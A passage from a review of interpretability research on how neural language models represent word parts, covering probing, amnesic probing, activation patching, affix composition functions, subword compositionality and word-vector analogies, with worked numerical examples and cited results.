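A probe can also memorize particular words. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measures this for a network that translates Czech by comparing accuracy on words that appeared in the probe's training data with accuracy on words that didn't. A linear part-of-speech probe trained on embeddings from only 50 sentences scored 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences, the gap shrank to about 5 points. The gap was smaller for hidden states, never exceeding 5 points. The comparison mostly covers rarer words, since common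 ones appear in any large sample of sentences.

Keeping whole words apart isn't enough when words share stems. A probe that trained on "kindly" and "unkind" already knows something about "kindness". Research on networks that inflect words had the same trouble. *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?* (2021) compares ordinary test sets with ones that share no dictionary words with the training data, and concludes that the overlap had hidden how hard the task was. *Morphological Inflection* (2023) distinguishes four cases, according to whether the test item shares its dictionary word, its grammatical category, both or neither with the training data. The same scheme works for stems and affixes:

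| Already in the probe's training words | Example of a test word | Shortcut still available |
|---|---|---|
| Stem and affix, in different words | "sadness", after "sadly" and "kindness" | remembering either part |
| Affix only | "boldness", after "kindness" | detecting "ness" |
| Stem only | "rarity", after "rarely" | remembering the stem |
| Neither | "rarity", after "kindness" | length, frequency, general resemblance |

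A probe can therefore still succeed by detecting the "ness" token when its data is split by stem, but not when it is split by affix. If a probe trained on "-ness" nouns also recognizes "-ity" nouns, it has found something more general than one ending. But the model may still have memorized "rarity" as a quality noun, and splitting the probe's data can't rule that out. An invented noun in "-ity" would be a better test, because the model couldn't have memorized it.

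### Removing a property

To find out whether the model uses a property, we can delete it from the vectors and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) call this method amnesic probing, in the paper *Amnesic Probing*. It has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe, to check that the property is there to remove.
2. Remove the direction w that the probe uses, by subtracting from each hidden state the part that lies along it: h′ = h − (h·w ÷ w·w) w. If h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then h·w = 4 and w·w = 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The dot product of h′ with w is zero, so this probe can no longer distinguish anything. Another probe might, so the researchers train a new one and remove its direction too, until no linear probe beats guessing the commonest label.
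3. Remove the same number of random directions from a fresh copy. If that does as much harm, the damage says nothing about the property.
4. Add the correct labels back to the damaged vectors and retrain the output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of the property was enough to explain the damage.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's last layer. In the first set of tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it normally got 94% of the words right.

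| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well after the researchers removed that information. Even when they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, the removal lowered accuracy by less than one point. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much removing a property hurt word prediction.

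Amnesic probing depends on removing the property and nothing else. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the tests and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of them. For a finer set of 45 parts of speech, the original procedure needed 765 projections, which left almost nothing of BERT's 768-number vectors. A gentler method, which removes one direction per class, reduced word prediction to 65.4%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 93.9%. Part of speech does seem to matter for BERT's word prediction, but the original method removed too much to show this reliably.

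A model may use a piece of information even if removing it does no harm. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same answer. For example, if we delete "noun" from the vector for "kindness", the model may be able to recover it from the word "the" before "kindness".

### Activation patching

Patching replaces information instead of deleting it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the vector from one component, such as an attention head or a layer. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the saved vector into the same component. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark that affects the output.

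With word parts, the choice of place is critical. Say we replace the vector for "kind" in "kindness" with the vector for "sad", before the first layer. The model will then treat the word as "sadness", but this is exactly what would happen if we had typed "sadness". A model that had memorized both nouns would pass. Replacing the entire hidden state at the end of the word has the opposite problem, because it transfers everything about the word at once, whether or not the model represents the parts separately. (Researchers have still learned a good deal from patching about where split words come together.)

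A more precise test swaps only one direction within the vector. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives:

patched B = B + (v·A − v·B) v

The patched vector matches A along v and B in every other respect. If v encoded the stem, the patch would replace B's stem with A's and leave B's affix unchanged.

### Searching for the direction

Researchers usually don't know v in advance, so distributed alignment search finds it by training. The researcher collects pairs of inputs that differ in one property and records the answer the model should give if only that property were swapped. The search starts with an arbitrary direction, patches along it, compares the model's answer with the desired one, and adjusts the direction slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the researcher tests the direction on new pairs.

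The danger is that the search optimizes for the very effect that is supposed to count as evidence. Makelov and colleagues show how it can succeed at a place where the model doesn't use the property at all. In a simplified version, each vector has two numbers. The first is 1 in run A and −1 in run B, so it encodes the property, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number, which is 0 in both runs. Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1) ÷ √2:

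patched B = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1) ÷ √2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, although it was 0 in both original runs, and the output changes as if the property had been swapped. The diagonal's information about the property comes from a number the model ignores, and its effect on the output comes from the second number, which normally never varies. Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a real model, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied, and they argue that such directions should be common.

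Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that this definition of an illusion would also cover intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions seen in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues did use the same search to find a direction that the model uses for the same task, in the hidden states rather than inside an MLP, and confirmed its role with further experiments. But the arithmetic above still holds, so a changed answer isn't sufficient evidence by itself. Researchers also need to show that the direction varies in normal runs and that later layers use that variation.

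The search can also produce false positives. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) cites earlier work in which the search found directions with substantial effects in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. More flexible searches are more prone to this problem. According to Barez and colleagues, a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a random network to any causal structure the researcher chooses. Zadrozny's lookup tables raise much the same problem, since they can make any set of meanings compositional.

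Rozner and Shain propose an alternative that involves no search. They briefly retrain a model on one altered example, such as "The man was tall than the boy" instead of "taller", and see which other words the change affects. They tested comparatives in "-er" and nouns like "teacher". In an untrained network, the change spread to words that shared tokens, whatever their suffix meant. In the trained model, RoBERTa, it spread from comparatives to other comparatives and from nouns like "teacher" to similar nouns, with almost no transfer between the two groups. The model seems to distinguish two suffixes with the same spelling. The rest of the sentence probably helps, since "than" signals a comparative, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the suffix contributes.

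### Which claims each method supports

This table goes from the weakest claim about a model's internal workings to the strongest, assuming that the researchers ran the appropriate controls.

| Method | Claim it can support | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The vectors contain the information | The model may not use it |
| Removal | The output depends on what was removed | Other information may have gone with it |
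| Patching a whole vector | This place carries information that changes the output | The vector may hold a stored whole word |
| Patching one direction | This direction carries this property | The patch may create an effect that normal runs lack |

Attention weights would come near the top, with the probes, because a large weight need not have much effect on the output.

Even the last row falls short of a full explanation. Barez and colleagues estimate that when researchers trace a behaviour to a set of components, those components typically account for 60–80% of it. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. Researchers only partly follow this advice. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on transformers' syntactic abilities. Probing has declined since a prominent critique in 2022, but only 19%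 of the studies used interventions.

Tests on invented words, like Berko's, don't fit into this ranking, because they examine behaviour and leave the inside of the model alone. But they can rule out stored words, which none of the four methods can do with familiar words. (New drug names can serve the same purpose.)

It would therefore make sense to intervene on invented words. A researcher could tell a model that to "flim" a letter is to fold it, then ask what it means to "reflim" one. If the model answers "fold it again", the researcher could replace the direction that seems to encode "re-" with the one for "un-". A model that combines the parts should now answer "unfold it", which it can't have retrieved from a stored entry for "unflim". It could still have worked by analogy with "unfold", so the experiment would need many stems, including some whose meanings have no familiar "un-" verb.

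## Can a word's vector be computed from the vectors of its parts?

A composition function predicts a word's vector from the vectors of its parts. The natural test is to compare that prediction with the word's actual vector. Researchers first did this with vectors that summarize how words occur in text, and later with the tokens of large language models.

### Vectors from word counts

In *Compositional-ly Derived Representations of Morphologically Complex Words in Distributional Semantics* (2013), Lazaridou, Marelli and colleagues compared several composition functions for English affixes. They used about 2.8 billion words of text from web pages, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus. For each of roughly 20,000 words, they counted the content words that occurred within two places of it.

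They then converted the counts into a measure of association called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(t, c) = log [p(t, c) ÷ (p(t) × p(c))]

Here p(t, c) is the probability of finding the words t and c together, and p(t) × p(c) is the probability expected by chance. If two words occur together 100 times as often as expected by chance, the ratio is 100. The researchers replaced negative values with zero and compressed each word's scores into a vector of 350 numbers.

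The counting program treats "nameless" as a single item, just like "dog". It never compares the spelling of "nameless" with that of "name", so any relation between the vectors for those two words comes from how people use them.

Affixes are a problem for this method because an affix such as "-less" never occurs alone. One solution is to pool the contexts of all the words that contain the affix, so that the vector for "re-" summarizes the contexts of words such as "redo", "remake" and "retry". The other is to treat the affix as an operation on the stem's vector, so that the affix needs no vector of its own.

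### Four ways to make "nameless"

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The first measures how strongly a word is associated with "own", and the second with "lack". Let "name" be s = (4, 1), and let the pooled vector for "-less" be a = (1, 3). The operation is a matrix M with top row (0.5, 0) and bottom row (1, 1). These numbers are invented, except the weights in the second row of the table, which Lazaridou and colleagues estimated from their data.

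| Composition function | Formula | "Nameless" |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | s + a | (5, 4) |
| Weighted addition | 0.33s + 0.16a | (1.48, 0.81) |
| Multiplication | (s₁ × a₁, s₂ × a₂) | (4, 3) |
| Matrix | Ms | (2, 5) |

To apply the matrix, we take the dot product of each row with the stem's vector. The top row gives 0.5 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 2, and the bottom row gives 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 5. The result is less strongly associated with "own" than "name" is, and much more strongly associated with "lack".

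The matrix can also change different stems by different amounts. If "home" is (2, 1), the matrix turns it into (1, 3), a change of (−1, 2). For "name" the change was (−2, 4). Addition adds the same vector, (1, 3), to both words.

Marelli and Baroni illustrate the advantage of a matrix with "re-", which roughly means "again" in "re-sing" but "back to an earlier state" in "reopen". Verbs like "sing" often occur with "continuously", and verbs like "open" with "completely". A single matrix can therefore strengthen a verb's association with "again" in proportion to its association with "continuously", and its association with "back" in proportion to its association with "completely". Adding the same vector to every verb could not do this. Marelli and Baroni admit that this account of "re-" is far too simple. Inflection may need the same flexibility. According to *Semantic properties of English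 nominal pluralization* (2022), the change in a noun's vector from singular to plural differs between nouns for animals and nouns for people.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested a compromise called full addition, which multiplies the stem's vector by one matrix and the affix's vector by another, then adds the results (As + Ba). It uses the same two matrices for every affix.

### Estimating an affix from pairs of words

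The matrix for "re-" comes from pairs such as "think" and "rethink". A least-squares procedure finds the matrix that makes the predicted vectors as close as possible to the actual ones:

M = the matrix that minimizes the sum, over all training pairs, of ‖M × stem − derived word‖²

Lazaridou and colleagues had only 86 training pairs for "re-". For 12 of their 18 affixes they had fewer than 350 pairs, and each vector contained 350 numbers, so a matrix could usually fit the pairs perfectly. They tested the functions only on words that were not in the training pairs, 50 per affix and 900 in total.

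Some of the 900 words were too rare or too ambiguous to have good vectors. The researchers asked people how closely each word was related to the words with the most similar vectors, and kept the 623 words that scored well. This table gives the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors for those words. The middle columns group the words by how closely people thought each was related to its stem.

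| Method | All words | Closely related to stem | Less related to stem | Words in "-less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem alone | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Multiplication | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Weighted addition | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Full addition | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Affix matrix | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Full addition and the affix matrix clearly beat the stem alone, so they capture something about the affix. The difference is largest for "-less", which changes a stem's meaning more than most suffixes do, and where the matrix scores twice as high as the stem alone. Every method does worse on words that people consider less related to their stems, as we would expect if the functions model regular composition.

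A second experiment used the 277 words with poor vectors. People rated how related each word was to the nearest neighbours of its predicted vector, on a scale from 1 to 7. The vectors from the text averaged 2.28, the stem alone 3.26, the affix matrix 3.09, full addition 3.99 and weighted addition 4.12. So when a word's vector from the text is poor, a computed vector can be better.

However, the nearest neighbour of a weighted sum was always the stem, and for full addition it was the stem in 73% of cases. Lazaridou and colleagues reply that the affix must contribute something, because both methods beat the stem alone. But the affix may not explain the whole advantage, because people rate most words as closely related to their stems, and a list of the stem's neighbours would normally leave out the stem. The matrix relied less on the stem but sometimes took words too literally. Its vector for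 "florist" was near "ornithologist", "naturalist" and "botanist", as if a florist were someone who studies flora.

### New words and human readers

Marelli and Baroni estimated matrices for 34 affixes and used them to predict how people respond to words. In one test, they attached six affixes to common stems to make 600 words that never occurred in the 2.8 billion words of text. Ten people rated how easy it was to assign each one a meaning. "Harassable" and "musketless" got high ratings, while "windowist" and "dawnable" got low ones.

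Two properties of the predicted vectors helped explain these ratings. One was entropy, which is high when a vector's values are spread evenly instead of concentrated in a few dimensions. Words with high entropy were harder to interpret, presumably because their vectors weren't associated with any particular topic. The other was the cosine between the vectors of the new word and its stem, with ratings highest at about 0.4. "Opticianist" was too close to its stem, since it would mean the same thing as "optician", and "windowist" was too far from "window".

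This result is impressive because the matrices were estimated only from existing words, with no information about which new words make sense. But it doesn't rule out analogy with known words. Nouns that take "-ist" often name instruments or fields of study, and "window" resembles neither. Marelli and Baroni did not compare their matrices with a method that uses only the most similar known words. They describe their system as a mixture, in which rules apply to any stem but their content is learned from examples.

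They also examined the 236 new words that people found most meaningful. The predicted vector for "pastureless" was near "barren", and the one for "disagreer" was near "doubter". On a seven-point scale, people rated such neighbours as slightly more related to the new word (2.41) than to its stem (2.19) or to a random word (1.87). All the ratings are low, which Marelli and Baroni attribute to the difficulty of judging unfamiliar words.

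The matrices also give some information about a word whose stem is unknown. Each one includes a constant term, which is added whatever the stem is and roughly represents the average word with that affix. For "-ness", 19 of the 20 words nearest to this average contained the suffix, compared with 11 of 20 for "-er". Many of the other nine were professions, such as "salesman", and a profession would be a sensible guess for the word describing Berko's man who zibs.

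For existing words, the computed vector can reflect what the parts suggest instead of what the word actually means, an error typical of composition. The actual vector for "nervous" is near "anxious" and "panicky", but the one computed from "nerve" and "-ous" is near "bronchial", "nasal" and "intestinal". The computed vector for "archer" is near "carver" and "carpenter", because "arch" is now an architectural term. But the method correctly handles some words whose meanings supposedly can't be worked out from their parts. It places "heartless" near "unfeeling" and "callous", since people already use "heart" figuratively.

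Marelli and Baroni then compared two measures of semantic transparency. Both take the cosine between the stem's vector and the derived word's vector, but one uses the derived word's actual vector and the other its computed vector. On 900 pairs of stems and derived words, the measure based on actual vectors predicted people's ratings of relatedness slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.36, against 0.32).

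However, when people had to decide as quickly as possible whether a string was a real word, the computed vectors explained their response times to 3,806 words better than the actual vectors did. A common stem helped people more when the affix left the stem's meaning largely intact, while the frequency of the whole word mattered more when the affix changed that meaning a lot.

The priming results are weaker. Marelli and Baroni reanalysed an experiment with 45 pairs such as "dealer" and "deal", in which the first word appeared for 43, 72 or 230 milliseconds. A higher cosine should go with a shorter recognition time for the stem, so the expected correlation is negative.

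| Time the first word was visible | Computed vectors | Actual vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 43 ms | −0.38 | −0.27 (not significant) |
| 72 ms | −0.24 (not significant) | −0.53 |
| 230 ms | −0.22 (not significant) | −0.54 |

One proposed account is that readers first combine the parts quickly and then retrieve the stored meaning of the whole word. The results at the longer times fit this account fairly well. At 43 milliseconds, however, the two correlations are too similar to show that combination comes first, given only 45 pairs.

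### Finding the parts and the meaning together

The affix matrices need someone to identify the stem and affix beforehand. Cotterell and Schütze (2017), in *Joint Semantic Synthesis and Morphological Analysis of the Derived Word*, built a model that divides a word and composes its meaning at the same time. It gives each possible analysis a score with three terms:

score = −‖v − C(s)‖² ÷ 2σ² + segmentation score + spelling score

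Here v is the word's actual vector, s is a proposed division into morphemes, and C(s) is the vector composed from them. The first term penalizes divisions for which C(s) is far from v, and σ controls how severe the penalty is. The segmentation score measures how plausible the division is as a sequence of morphemes. The spelling score covers changes such as the loss of "le" when "questionable" becomes "questionably". Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities.

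Meaning can show how to divide a word when its spelling is ambiguous. "Vicious" comes from "vice", so "curious" could in principle come from "cure", but "curious" and "cure" occur in very different contexts, which is evidence against that division. Adding word vectors raised the share of English words that the model divided correctly from 77% to 82%. When the researchers supplied the correct underlying spelling, adding the vectors raised the share only from 94% to 95%, so the vectors mainly helped to undo spelling changes.

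Cotterell and Schütze also repeated Lazaridou and colleagues' test with newer vectors and found that the choice of vectors mattered far more than the choice of function. One set of vectors recorded the words within five places of the target. Another recorded words connected to it grammatically, such as its subject or object.

| Composition function | Nearby words | Grammatically connected words |
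|---|---|---|
| Stem alone | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Addition | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.58 | 0.81 |

Changing the vectors raises the cosine by 0.23, much more than the 0.02 gained by replacing addition with a neural network. Part of the 0.8 cosine may come from grammar, which would make it weaker evidence that meanings compose. Vectors of this kind group words by grammatical behaviour, so a function could do well on "quickly" just by predicting a typical adverb. Two other results also suggest that grammar contributes to the score. With the grammatical vectors, addition did almost as well on words that are less related to their stems (0.77) as on closely related ones (0.79). Networks that read only a word's letters, with no information about morphemes, reached 0.75.

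The scores also varied by affix. "-ly" scored highest, about 20 points above "-er". Words like "homer" (in baseball) and "cutter" (the boat) lowered the score for "-er".

### Adding up tokens in large language models

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, asked whether the vectors inside language models add up in a similar way. They needed words for which a model has both a vector for the whole word and vectors for its pieces. They found 3,432 English words that are single tokens in all six models they studied and can also be split into two other tokens. For example, "limit" is a token, and so are "li" and "mit".

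The pieces are often not morphemes. "Numeric" can be cut into "n" and "umeric", "num" and "eric", or "numer" and "ic". The researchers picked an available cut at random and repeated the experiment three times. They gave the model the whole word and each piece separately, recorded the vectors at every layer, and combined the two pieces' vectors by addition, multiplication or absolute difference.

The combined vectors may have the right arrangement but the wrong orientation. Suppose the combined vectors for two words are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while their actual vectors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Neither pair matches, but rotating the combined vectors by 90 degrees makes both match perfectly. Procrustes analysis finds the best such rotation (or reflection) for a whole set of words:

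W* = the orthogonal matrix W that minimizes ‖WX − Y‖ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ

Each column of X is a combined vector for a word, and the matching column of Y is that word's actual vector. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. Leaving out the stretch, Σ, gives the best orthogonal matrix.

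An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so Procrustes analysis is much stricter than fitting an unrestricted affix matrix. For example, if two words have combined vectors at right angles but actual vectors that point the same way, no orthogonal matrix can map both combined vectors onto the actual ones.

Peng and colleagues fitted the rotation on 2,745 words and tested it on the other 687. The score is the share of test words for which the rotated vector was closer to the correct word's vector than to any other word's.

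Addition did best in every model and at every layer, probably because it preserves what the two pieces have in common. For example, the invented vectors (2, −1) and (1, −3) add up to (3, −4), which keeps the negative second number. Their product, (2, 3), and their absolute difference, (1, 2), lose the sign, and a rotation cannot restore it for all words at once. But these were weak alternatives, and the study did not test weighted addition or, more importantly, one piece's vector on its own.

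The six models formed three groups:

| Models | Fit between added pieces and whole words |
|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 | High, including in the later layers |
| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | Good at first, then falls in the later layers |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Moderate for the embeddings, then falls almost immediately |

The patterns were much the same in versions of these models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, so the differences probably arise in the main training. Peng and colleagues suspect the mix of training data, but the developers have not published enough detail to check this. Peng and colleagues interpret the groups as three composition strategies. This classification is tentative because it is based on only six models, two of which are successive versions of Llama.

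The low scores for Llama don't show that it fails to compose. When the researchers gave it both pieces together and then added their vectors, the fit became high in its middle layers. The fit also improved in the other models. But in this version of the test, attention can carry information from the first piece to the second before the researchers add the vectors, so the second vector may already represent the whole word. If it does, the good fit reflects the model's own processing more than the addition.

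Peng and colleagues also compared 2,316 root words, such as "dog" and "progress", with 1,116 words with internal structure, such as "prepared", "intensive" and "hotpot". As they had predicted, addition fitted the structured words better than the root words in all the models.

### What a good fit shows

A good fit shows that an outside function can predict a word's vector from the vectors of its parts, but not that the system produced the vector that way. In the word-count experiments, the program treated "nameless" as one unbroken string and built its vector by counting neighbouring words, so it did not compose the vector from parts. An affix matrix can still predict the result because English speakers use words ending in "-less" in regular ways, and the counts reflect this.

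The same is true of word2vec, a small neural network that learns one vector per word and has no access to spelling. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) examined 15,342 words and found that word2vec's vectors correlate with the presence of 81 suffixes, far more strongly than when they shuffled the words and suffixes. But here too, the regularity came from the text, and nothing inside word2vec combined a stem with a suffix.

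Peng and colleagues' test has a similar limitation. When a model receives "limit" as one token, it looks up one stored embedding and doesn't use the vectors for "li" and "mit". Training may have given the whole and the pieces related vectors because they occur in related contexts. "Numer", for instance, could get part of its meaning from other words that contain it. These related vectors might well make composition easier when the model receives a word in pieces, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses them that way.

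In their introduction, Peng and colleagues argue that models must compose systematically because the number of possible inputs grows too fast for a model to memorize them all. This is a good argument about long texts, but it is much weaker for common words like the 3,432 in this study, which all have their own stored embeddings.

The advantage for words with internal structure is more suggestive, but it has simpler explanations. One piece may already be most of the word. If "prepared" is cut into "prepare" and "d", the sum of their vectors could be close to the vector for "prepared" even if "d" contributed nothing. Structured words are also generally longer, so their pieces are longer and more distinctive than "li", which occurs in many unrelated words. A fairer comparison would match the two groups for length and frequency, include the longer piece alone as a baseline, and separate cuts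 that follow morpheme boundaries from cuts that don't.

Peng and colleagues also trained a linear probe to distinguish the two groups. On the added vectors it scored over 80% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with about 56% for random guessing. They take this as a sign that the vectors preserve information about content, but the probe could have detected suffix tokens. For a linear probe with weights w and pieces a and b:

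w · (a + b) = w · a + w · b

The probe's score for the sum is the sum of its scores for the pieces, so if it gives "ing" and "ed" high scores, it can identify many structured words without any information about how the pieces fit together.

This shortcut can't explain everything, since many cuts don't isolate a suffix, and the probe did slightly better on whole-word vectors, which contain no separate suffix token. But in another experiment, Peng and colleagues predicted the number of letters in a word from its whole-word vector much more accurately than chance. A probe could therefore have relied partly on structured words being longer.

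A more convincing test would put a computed vector back into the model and check whether the model can use it. Kaplan and colleagues came close to this by taking the hidden state that a model forms for a split word, converting it into an embedding with Procrustes analysis, and adding it to the vocabulary as a new token, without retraining the model. This tests whether later layers can use the vector, which a high cosine can't establish. But their vector came from the model's own processing of the pieces. To test an affix function, researchers would have to insert the vector that the function predicts, preferably for a new word like "musketless", and check whether the model treats it as meaning "without muskets".

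## Do language models represent an ending as a direction in their vectors?

Adding vectors worked fairly well in several of the experiments on affixes and tokens. If the past tense works this way, adding the same vector should turn "walk" into "walked" and "jump" into "jumped". The ending would then correspond to a direction in the vector space. Researchers have looked for such directions since 2013, first in vectors for whole words and later inside transformers.

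### "Walked" minus "walk"

This example uses invented vectors with three numbers each.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| walk | (4, 1, 0) |
| walked | (4, 1, 2) |
| jump | (1, 4, 0) |
| jumped | (1, 5, 2) |

"Walked" minus "walk" is (0, 0, 2). Adding this offset to "jump" gives (1, 4, 2). No word has exactly that vector, so the method chooses the word whose vector has the highest cosine with it, which is "jumped" (0.996). For any question of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", the rule is:

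answer = the word x that maximizes cos(x, a* − a + b)

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) correctly answered almost 40% of a set of questions about grammatical forms by adding and subtracting word vectors. A random guess from a large vocabulary would almost never be right, so many researchers took the result as evidence that the vectors encode grammatical relations as consistent offsets.

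Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that the method can succeed without a consistent offset. By convention, the three words in the question are excluded as answers. In the example above, once "jump" is excluded, the word nearest to "jump" is "jumped" (0.93), so we would get the right answer without the offset. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it gives (1, 4, −2), and the nearest permitted word is still "jumped" (0.68).

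Linzen found the same thing in real word2vec vectors. For plurals, choosing the singular's nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. When Linzen allowed every word as an answer, the offset method nearly always failed, because the nearest word was the starting word in 93% of cases.

The offset helped overall. Across 14 relations, the usual offset method averaged 60% accuracy, 36 percentage points higher than choosing the nearest neighbour. Ignoring the offset worked badly for superlatives, so correct superlatives are better evidence of a consistent offset than correct plurals are.

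### Inflection and derivation

The standard test questions included few derived words. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) therefore introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, including ten inflectional and ten derivational relations. One set of vectors scored 80.4% on the standard questions but only 28.5% on BATS.

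These are some of the results for vectors built from word counts:

| Relation | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | student, students | 71% |
| "-ing" form | follow, following | 71% |
| Comparative | strong, stronger | 61% |
| Past tense | follow, followed | 32% |
| "re-" | create, recreate | 24% |
| "-ness" | same, sameness | 13% |
| "-er" | provide, provider | 2% |
| "-less" | life, lifeless | 0% |

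The zero for "-less" is surprising, because an affix matrix improved on the stem alone more for "-less" than for any other suffix. But this test is harder, because a predicted vector for "lifeless" can have a fairly high cosine with the actual vector and still be closer to the vector of another of the 300,000 words in the vocabulary.

An offset from a single pair also picks up whatever is peculiar to that pair. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) compared it with two methods that learn from many pairs. One averages the offsets. The other trains a classifier to recognize the target class, such as nouns in "-ness", and multiplies the classifier's probability for each candidate word by the candidate's cosine with the stem. These are the results for word2vec vectors:

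| Method | Inflection | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Offset from one pair | 61.0% | 11.2% |
| Average offset | 69.8% | 15.2% |
| Target class and closeness to stem | 87.2% | 45.6% |

So a failed offset doesn't show that the vectors lack the information. But the method that works best doesn't depend on a common step from stem to derived word. It requires only that nouns in "-ness" have something in common and that each one is fairly close to its own stem. Averaging the offsets tests for a common step more directly, and it barely helps with derivation.

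### From "big" to "biggest" inside a transformer

A transformer offers a better test, because researchers can prompt it for a word form and examine how it computes the answer from the stem. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-J, an openly available model, for 47 relations. Most were factual, such as which instrument a musician plays, but three were inflections: the past tense, the comparative and the superlative.

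Suppose the prompt asks for the superlative of "big". Let s be the hidden state at "big" in a middle layer, and let F(s) be the vector in the last layer from which the model predicts its answer. Many nonlinear steps lie between them. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether one simple formula could replace them all:

F(s) ≈ βWs + b

To obtain W, the researchers measured how much each number in the output changes when each number in s changes slightly. These rates form a matrix for each word, and W is the average of the matrices for eight example words. The vector b is a constant, also averaged over the examples. The scaling factor β corrects for W underestimating how much the output changes. An affix matrix has a similar form, but researchers fit it to pairs of words, whereas they derive W from the model's own computation.

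The formula gave the same first token as the model for 93% of superlatives, but for fewer than 6% of companies' chief executives, even though the model could name many of them. Adding only a fixed vector to s did worse than the full formula in every category of relation.

Hernandez and colleagues also used W in reverse, to find a change to s that would make the model give a different answer. This succeeded for 97% of superlatives. In another example, the edit changed the model's answer for the past tense of "close" from "closed" to "walked". The prompt still asked for the past tense, so the edit changed only the verb. This supports the claim that s determines which verb the model inflects, but it doesn't identify a direction for "-ed".

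### The same method on BATS

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) applied the method to relations from BATS. They tested three versions of the formula: the full one, one with only the matrix (Ws), and one with only the constant (s + b).

| Relations | Matrix and constant | Matrix alone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations | 95% | 90% |
| Other relations | 61% | 40% |

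The constant alone could not reproduce the morphological relations, so Xia and Kalita conclude that the model represents them by multiplication rather than addition. This is evidence against a single fixed step, but addition might have failed for other reasons. The offset has to map a middle layer to the last one, and the two layers may encode the same word quite differently. Addition also did better on relations with few possible answers, such as the colours of things, where a constant can make the common colours more likely. Nearly every noun has a different plural, so the output has to preserve the identity of the stem.

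The high scores for morphology partly reflect the scoring, which compares only the first token. If a tokenizer splits "sameness" into "same" and "ness", the correct first token is "same", and a formula that merely repeats the stem gets full marks. Xia and Kalita counted how often the matrix produced the whole form:

| Relation | Correct form | Stem only | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 42 | 0 | 0 |
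| "-tion" | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| "-ness" | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The matrix clearly produces plurals, but for "-ness" it mostly returns the adjective. Prefixes have the opposite problem, because a formula could often match the model without identifying the stem. The correct answers for "un-", for example, begin with only seven different tokens.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) could largely predict how well the formula would work for a relation without using the relation. They measured what a model was likely to output about each subject after the neutral words "is known for", and this measure correlated strongly (0.74) with the formula's success across 28 relations. They excluded relations between word forms, for which that prompt makes no sense. If the same is true of word forms, a good score for plurals may mean mainly that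 the vector for "dog" already makes "dogs" a likely output, a problem much like Linzen's objection about nearest neighbours.

### What counts as a linear representation

Work on grammatical directions in transformers often starts from pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe three claims that Park, Choe and Veitch distinguished in 2024. The differences between all such pairs might lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe might be able to measure the feature, or adding a vector might change it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the last condition as an inequality, in which ℓ is the model's vector, d the direction and α the size of the step:

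P(feature | ℓ + αd) > P(feature | ℓ)

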